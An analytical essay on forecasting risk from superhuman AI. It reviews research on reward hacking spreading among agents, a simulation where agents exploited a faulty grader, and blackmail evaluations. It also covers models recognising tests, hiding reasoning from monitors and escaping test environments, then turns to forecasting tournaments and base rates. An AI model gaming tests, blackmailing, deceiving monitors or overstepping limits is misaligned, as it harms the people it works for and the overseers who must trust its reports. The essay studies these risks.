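The comparison with corporations becomes literal when AI agents staff the organisation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form for this, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The paper begins with a hypothetical case in which a man lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can establish which AI made that decision.

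An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be liable in its own name. Each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate, which would let investigators trace the A-corp to its human owners. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other AI systems limited permissions. Since AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals. They predict that A-corps that shared control with the wrong systems would go bankrupt. The survivors would pursue consistent goals and avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would leave them with fewer resources.

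This is a clever substitute for the prison sentence that deters a human manager, and it answers Chesterman's worry about a car that owns nothing. But it would remove much of what makes ordinary corporations safe. An A-corp needs no employees who might refuse orders, and competition would select for the coherence that human companies lack. The proposal would also give AI systems a lawful way to accumulate wealth. Fines deter an A-corp only while courts are strong enough to collect them, so the proposal suits AI that is weaker than the state much better than AI that might defeat it.

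An organisation of AI agents can also go wrong for reasons other than shared goals. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among agents in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also open a shared file of their teammates' code, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

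These results come from the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty file | 33% |
| File contained only honest work | 4% |
| File contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33 percent arose largely from one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Approval also made agents more likely to copy a cheat. Adding a line to the file to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. That 68 percent still cheated suggests that agents also copied the cheat simply because it showed them how to pass.

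Vaid then placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds, but it reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. In smaller teams, a warning worked well if the system had not yet approved the cheat, with 20 percent of agents cheating after the warning. Once the system had approved the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning.

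Human employees also copy colleagues who get away with breaking rules, but they differ in character, and one stubborn accountant can stop a fraud. A company that fills every post with the same model may have no such accountant. Mixing models could help. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a manager can't rely on the developer's name when choosing a model. The experiments also covered only one kind of minor cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

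In a Google DeepMind simulation, cheating arose among AI agents without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and had correctly solved 37 after 57 minutes, when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and some agents that were reluctant at first adopted it under competitive pressure. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. A human supervisor who was away for those 27 minutes could have missed the whole episode.

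## Whether the behaviour of today's AI predicts that of much stronger systems

Developers who find their agents cheating can retrain them and check whether the next model cheats less. Over several generations, these checks build a record of how well aligned their models are. If that record also applies to superhuman AI, it is better evidence than the history of human dominance or corporations, since superhuman AI will probably come from the same companies. If it doesn't, misbehaviour could fall to zero in every test without making people any safer from superhuman AI.

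Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives reasons for relying on the record of today's AI in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His main measure is automated auditing. One AI puts a model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best so far, because researchers can use it to find a problem, train against that problem and see whether the score improves. Early in 2025, he was worried enough about models that lied and cheated to write an internal memo about them. By the end of the year, new models scored much better, and fairly simple changes to their training had helped a lot. He expects AI to keep improving in small steps, so that safeguards can develop along with it.

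Yudkowsky and Soares argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say engineers can experiment only before an AI is able to escape human control and kill everyone, but their methods have to work after that point. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. On this view, people can learn little about an AI that could take power by studying one that couldn't.

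### Why good behaviour might not last

Until it had a real opportunity to seize power, an AI that wanted power would behave just like one that didn't. If it tried while it was too weak, it would fail and its developers would retrain it, so its best plan would be to do its job well. Similarly, a cashier who has never stolen from the till may be honest, or may be holding back only because there is a camera.

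Developers can use a test to distinguish a well-aligned model from a power-seeking one, which would take power if it could, only if the power-seeking model doesn't recognise the test. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is power-seeking. A well-aligned model passes their test 99 percent of the time, and a power-seeking model that mistakes the test for real life passes 30 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is power-seeking to 7 percent. But if a power-seeking model recognises the test and also passes 99 percent of the time, the chance stays at 20 percent, however often the developers repeat the test.

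Greater capability also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose each generation of AI has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw that appears only in use. The chance of at least one such flaw over ten generations is then about 40 percent. Developers can repair these flaws one at a time as long as they can shut down a faulty system. If the system can prevent shutdown, they could lose the chance to repair even a single flaw.

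This reasoning is weaker if the threshold is gradual. An AI will probably be able to steal a little money before it can defeat a government, and some misaligned systems would be impatient or misjudge their chances. Their failed attempts would be warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares also can't use the good behaviour of today's AI as evidence for their view, since they would expect it whether or not AI is well aligned. They need a separate reason to think that training will produce systems that want power.

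Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that enough training on long tasks, such as running a business, could produce an AI that consistently pursues long-term goals of its own. Companies could make a lot of money from such training, and success at these tasks depends on gathering resources and influence. The AI would have a reason to act as its developers wish during training, because they might otherwise change its goals. Training would then stop correcting the goals, since the AI would already be behaving as the developers want. Around the beginning of 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent. In November 2025 he wrote that developers had done little such training so far, so the absence of the problem was weak evidence that it would never appear.

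Hubinger also expects the form of misbehaviour to change. A language model can imitate many characters, and one that resorts to blackmail is probably imitating the AI villains of fiction. A more capable model is better at working out how a real superintelligence would act, and training for success may favour imitating that superintelligence instead. If this new character were misaligned, it would hide its misalignment much better than the villains do. Developers could therefore stop models from imitating fictional villains and still be unprepared for it.

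### How far alignment training carries over

Both positions depend on what a trained system does in situations unlike its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could achieve its goal unethically. In one, the agent reads emails showing that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Others tempt the agent to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of cases, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

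Kutasov and colleagues think the older models failed because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. Claude had hardly any practice at behaving well while using tools, so it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about rogue AI. One sign of this is that it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

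They then gave one of these older models, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of additional training and averaged its misbehaviour over the three types of dilemma:

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | 1% |
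| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training on advice is the most encouraging result, because it taught the model to act well in situations unlike the training. In the training conversations, the AI advised a person who faced a dilemma but did not face one itself. This method needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Two released models show a similar difference. Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A misbehaviour score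 near zero may therefore reflect training on similar dilemmas rather than a general improvement in behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. This cut the model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of the constitution documents also survived later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But the tasks in that later training were about avoiding harm, so they didn't show whether a good character survives training that rewards success at very hard tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that it reliably does. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he warns that under enough pressure a model can learn to adapt thoughts that seem aligned so that they justify whatever achieves the goal.

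A few fixes carry over from smaller models to larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Forecasters need this kind of extrapolation, but to systems that differ far more from the ones tested. The agents could train the original models in about half an hour on a single chip, and none of the models was close to being able to take over the world.

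By December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging about Anthropic's training as a whole. Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Claude, wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some methods worked much better than others and the tests covered only a few kinds of situation. Real incidents also suggest that training often carries over poorly. Fortune (2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have left test environments and broken into real computer systems, and Pachocki notes that OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while overstepping other limits.

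### Misbehaviour across successive models

AI misbehaviour fell in 2025, whereas it should have risen over the past two years if greater intelligence by itself made AI behave worse. Leike reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and that Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved, and GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

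The trend in 2026 is less regular, according to the companies' own comparisons:

| Developer | Newer model | Earlier model | Change in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Less on most measures |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Slightly more |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | Less |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Slightly more |
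| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 | Goes beyond the user's intent more often, though still rarely |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Goes beyond an authorised target in 0% of cases instead of 48%, in one test |

These comparisons can't be combined into a single scale, because the companies use different tests and revise them. Even a single model can improve in some ways and get worse in others. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task.

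Sonnet 5 was also less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, which counts against the idea that misalignment simply grows with ability. Smarter models may better understand what people want, but Anthropic may also put more work into its best models, or those models may be better at noticing when they are being tested.

A more capable model can misbehave less often and still be more dangerous, because it can do more harm each time. If it misbehaves half as often but does four times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Its risk assessment still called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), from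 the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, argues that models across the field are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to keep up with the stakes.

### What the tests miss

A perfect test score doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. A company that ran it a million times a day might then see 3,000 cases each day. This assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

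The assumption is becoming harder to defend. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The fall from 48 to 0 percent could likewise reflect either a real improvement or Astra recognising the test.

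Leike had been less troubled by test awareness in earlier models. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. The resulting model was less suspicious and also less misaligned, whereas one would expect more misalignment if suspicion had been holding misbehaviour back. Leike therefore guessed that awareness explained only a small part of the progress in 2025. The guess was reasonable for Opus 4.5, but it needs to be checked again for each stronger model.

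Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to Pachocki, OpenAI tried not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, because a model rewarded only for the final result has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. A monitor can then catch the plan even when the model's behaviour looks good.

This method is getting weaker. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than its predecessors could without writing down its reasoning. Pachocki adds that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Models also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it is hard to keep to the old rule of leaving the reasoning unsupervised.

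Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned in a test, but not obviously better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. If he is right, monitoring a model's internal activity could remain useful after its behaviour and written reasoning stop being informative. Researchers would still have to recognise the thought among billions of internal signals, and Anthropic's interpretability team is now concentrating on work of this kind.

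### How insiders read the evidence

Leike and Hubinger agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Leike says he has never been more optimistic about alignment, while Hubinger is very worried about its future. But Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, and he thinks he might trust Claude 3 Opus's ideals, if it could think them through fully, over an average person's. Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode" because people can understand what their models do, and he regards aligning models that people can't understand as an unsolved problem.

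They disagree mainly about how capable an AI today's methods must be able to align. Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. It can then help them align stronger systems, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. That AI might be only slightly more capable than existing ones, in which case their behaviour would be good evidence about it. Work by Chen and colleagues gives this plan some support, because their AI agents found better fixes than 28 experienced researchers who each spent up to eight hours.

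But each of those failures already had a public benchmark, and Leike admits his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers. One reader of his essay warned that AIs doing research, if based on the same model, would make the same subtle mistakes and have nobody independent to catch them. Hubinger also supports the plan but expects that people will still have to do much of the hard work and may not have enough time at the end. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk depends heavily on effort. He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

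The tone became more pessimistic during 2026. In September Pachocki called Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. The same month Fortune reported a warning that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that senior employees are the most concerned.

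In a November article for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports the views of more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or shown their monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

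Employees who talk to a reporter are not a random sample, because worried employees have more reason to talk. But the companies have a commercial interest in describing their models as safe, and OpenAI's claim that Astra is its best-aligned model comes from a product announcement. Pachocki's essay deserves particular weight because he concedes a problem that his employer would have reason to play down.

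### Models the public never sees

People outside AI companies mostly see the models that the companies release. Leike mentions that early versions of Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, and that Anthropic corrected most of this before release. A researcher who studied only the released model would get a poor idea of what training tends to produce.

Choosing a model by its test score also makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5 percent of cases, tests each version 100 times and releases the one with the best score. That version will usually have misbehaved in two tests or fewer, although it is no better than the others. The company could correct the error by running new tests on that version, as long as it did not also use their results to choose which version to release.

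Released models are also weaker than the best ones that exist. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work but that the company did not plan to release. The Claude model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also unreleased, as Mills points out, and so were the models responsible for some of the most serious safety incidents. None of these models surpasses people in virtually every field, so insiders also have to extrapolate to superhuman AI, though less far.

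An unreleased model isn't necessarily badly aligned, because a company may have other reasons for keeping it to itself. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, which a well-behaved model can also have. An internal model can still do damage, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the most capable models behave better or worse than the ones people can buy.

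### Observations that would favour each position

Successful predictions would greatly strengthen Leike's position. Before training a much more capable model, developers could write down how often they expect it to misbehave in situations they have never used for training. If such forecasts held across several large jumps in ability, and the models' internal activity showed no sign that they had recognised the tests, present behaviour would look like a sound basis for extrapolation. The evidence would be stronger still if it included models that had spent months on tasks with real budgets, since this is where Hubinger expects trouble.

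Developers could also test whether better opportunities change behaviour by giving one model many versions of a simulated task in which it could gain unauthorised control, varying only its chance of success. It would be reassuring if the model refused equally often at 1 percent and at 99 percent, as long as it believed the situation was real. If it behaved perfectly when success was unlikely but cheated when success was nearly certain, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Their argument would also gain support if the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour widened with each generation of models, or if stronger models showed internal signs, absent in weaker ones, of plans they never wrote down.

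No such experiment can reproduce a real chance to take over the world, so Yudkowsky and Soares could reject even a long series of good results. But they would need to explain why an AI would pass up every smaller opportunity, including ones it thought it could take unnoticed, and wait for the largest. A patient and very capable AI might do that, but this becomes less plausible if researchers can also follow its thinking and find no trace of such a plan.

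## Whether base rates help with an unprecedented technology

Forecasting superhuman AI from animal extinctions, corporations or today's AI relies on the assumption that old cases can inform a forecast about a new one. Some critics think this assumption fails for something as new as superhuman AI, and that forecasters should instead work out how the technology would behave. Others answer that people who try to work out how new things will behave have often been wrong. Since 2022 several groups of forecasters have quantified the risks from AI, and enough time has passed to check some of their shorter-term predictions.

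### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* starts with a case where base rates work well. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work, the students said one day before the deadline. Someone who has seen hundreds of such cases can safely ignore a student's reasons why this time will be different. Yudkowsky compares the next essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that has yielded many similar balls. The old essays resemble the new one as much as they resemble each other, and much the same habits produce them all.

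Yudkowsky denies that self-improving AI belongs to any such class of similar cases. A LessWrong user called taw had classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by taw's count, had come true. Hanson had classed it with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have classed it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and concluded that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that AI had belonged to their class all along. He suspects that people in such debates look for a class that supports what they already believe. He prefers to reason about causes, even if this yields only vague predictions.

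Yudkowsky objects most to using a base rate to end an argument, as if experiments on homework showed that nobody should think about how a self-improving AI would work. Hanson replied that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments for far longer than most people and had never meant his projection to end the discussion. He sees the outside and inside views as ends of a scale. The outside view relies on features that are easy to observe, while the inside view relies on hidden mechanisms and longer chains of inference, which tend to be weak. This warning is fair, since "intelligence" and "self-improvement" are also abstractions. Hanson proposed checking how well people had previously used each side's preferred concepts.

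The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”*, he lists practices he has heard called by that name, including extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to a survey and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines is on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list. Reference classes got their good reputation from problems with many past cases, and Kokotajlo objects when people use that reputation to support a hunch. He wants people to stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name their method instead. One reviewer answered that people also misuse the word "truth" and that it is enough to ask speakers what they mean.

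Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should start a conversation, not end it. He responds to the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which one an estimate depends on. His own average, for example, depends on the species comparison. The first point is less helpful, because people disagree about which classes are plausible and have to discuss causes to settle that disagreement, as Yudkowsky wanted.

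Freitas-Groff also argues that claims about how AI would behave often have consequences that people can check elsewhere. For example, if every intelligent agent has reason to seek resources and protect itself, then animals and people should do so too. On this view, existing cases are useful even to someone who reasons entirely about causes, because they can show that a theory is wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

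The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting questions that resolve within about two years. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds, and those who succeeded earned money.

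The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

Such small estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. The experts may also have been unrepresentative, since about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended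 to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that the disagreement was only partly about AI.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

In the spring of 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

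The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited new political interest in AI. A gap was expected because the researchers had chosen participants who disagreed strongly. But each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the gap persisted.

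The two groups started from different base rates. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and participants mentioned earlier scares such as Y2K, the computer failures many people feared at the turn of the millennium. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. One sceptic countered that no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach. One concerned participant lowered their forecast once they learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose.

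Other concerned participants thought base rates were of little use because AI would change the world too much. The sceptics saw extinction as the end of a chain of unlikely events, while the concerned group saw survival that way. If either chain has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the whole chain has about a 3 percent chance. A sceptic would then put the risk of extinction at about 3 percent, and a concerned forecaster would put it at about 97 percent. These estimates differ only because the two forecasters treat different outcomes as the default, and a base rate is one of the few ways to argue about which default is right.

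The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One of its members conceded that such arguments are often wrong when no direct evidence supports them, which is itself an appeal to a reference class. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that the group relies on these arguments because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts more of the same can point to the past. This excuses the length of the arguments but doesn't make them more reliable.

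The groups agreed more about what AI might eventually do. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

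### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability the participants had given to what AI then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
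| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups had expected slower progress. The superforecasters predicted Olympiad gold for 2035 and the experts for 2030. The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so they deserve somewhat more trust on the speed of AI.

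Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so these misses don't reflect a general habit of expecting slow change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Extending a trend is one of the methods that Kokotajlo wants people to stop calling the outside view.

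Later forecasts of AI's test scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking. That forecast was probably too low partly because forecasters had not extended the existing trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

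A more recent check comes from mathematics. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. As OpenAI reported, its new model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, by September 21, 2026. Anthropic's Claude helped to find a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November. A 60 percent forecast is consistent with such a result, but anyone who thought it might well come within a year would have given a much higher chance of it by 2040.

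### Speed and the risk of extinction

These misses count against a low estimate of extinction risk to the extent that the estimate depended on slow progress, as it did for some sceptics. They expected that dangerous AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and much better robots, and that businesses would adopt AI slowly. One said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. If the technology he had in mind arrives a century early, some of the risk he placed after 2100 should move into this century.

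But most sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100. Their low estimates also rested on the beliefs that few AI systems would have goals that favour killing everyone, that killing everyone would be hard, and that people would respond to warnings. A gold medal in mathematics tests none of these beliefs. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues included a question on whether AI would solve new mathematical problems. By their measure, learning the answer would on average have slightly widened the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

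A hypothetical calculation shows how much speed could matter. Suppose a sceptic gives a 40 percent chance that AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone by 2100, a 5 percent chance that it would then try to, and a 6 percent chance that it would succeed. The product is 0.12 percent. If fast progress makes the first step certain, the estimate rises to 0.3 percent. If people also have less time to prepare and the AI's chance of success doubles, it rises to 0.6 percent. The sceptic would have been badly wrong about speed and should raise the estimate fivefold, but it would still be far below the concerned group's 20 percent.

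The institute also found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones.

### Two ways to misjudge something new

In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told the president that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. He was judging the bomb by the explosives he knew. Those all released energy through chemical reactions, so their record was very weak evidence about a weapon that split atomic nuclei.

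In the late 1990s, many investors made the opposite mistake of believing that the internet had freed companies from the old rules of business. Hanson used the "new dotcom economy" to warn people who think their case is an exception. Pets.com, an online pet shop, sold many of its goods for less than they cost, went public in February 2000 and announced its closure that November. Investors were right that the internet was new and would change shopping, but a shop still had to take in more than it spent, and the record of earlier shops was a good guide to what happens when it doesn't.

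Leahy and the investors both neglected the causes of the past records they were judging. Leahy relied on a record whose cause was absent from the new case, while the investors ignored one whose cause was still present. How new a technology looks is therefore a poor guide to whether a base rate applies. A base rate can apply to only some aspects of a technology. For example, AI could break every record for speed of invention while physical processes, such as concrete setting, still limit the speed of construction.

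### How far a comparison should move a forecast

If the new case belongs to the same population as the past cases, a forecaster should start from their base rate and adjust it only a little. Otherwise, the forecaster should treat a comparison as evidence about one specific claim, and change the forecast only as far as it depends on that claim. To update on this evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the record if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A record that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however vivid it is.

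Freitas-Groff recommends this method for adjusting his own base rates, and the participants in the 2023 project used it implicitly. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how their forecasts would change if METR or a similar group found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, or from odds of 1:999 to 1:99, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The forecast of a concerned participant under the alias Yael would rise from 22.9 to 30.5 percent, a ratio of only about 1.5. Yael already gave such a finding a 31.5 percent chance, so it would have surprised Yael less.

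People are not very good at guessing these ratios. Another question was about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants treated such events as a strong sign of danger when they spent about ten minutes on the question. When they spent an hour, their median estimate of the risk fell to 17 percent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

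An example with invented numbers shows how the rule applies to the species comparison. Suppose that, before considering human dominance, a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to the claim that a large lead in intelligence is generally enough to take control. She thinks AI has a 4 percent chance of causing extinction if the claim is true and a 0.5 percent chance if it is false, so her forecast for extinction is 1.2 percent. She then estimates that humans had an 80 percent chance of becoming dominant if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false, since shared culture could also have made them dominant. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises her odds on the claim from 1:4 to 1:1. Her forecast for extinction rises to 2.25 percent, less than double the original, although her odds on the claim quadrupled.

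She should also count evidence against the claim, such as chimpanzees' lack of control over mice. If she thinks this evidence is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the combined ratio falls to 2 and the forecast to about 1.7 percent. She should not give mammoths, moas and dodos separate ratios, because the newcomer was humans in all three cases.

If she can't decide whether the combined ratio is 1 or 4, she can report a range of 1.2 to 2.25 percent instead of picking a number in the middle. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends something similar, on the grounds that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and not from chance. If one face of a die has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and only looking at those three faces can narrow the range.
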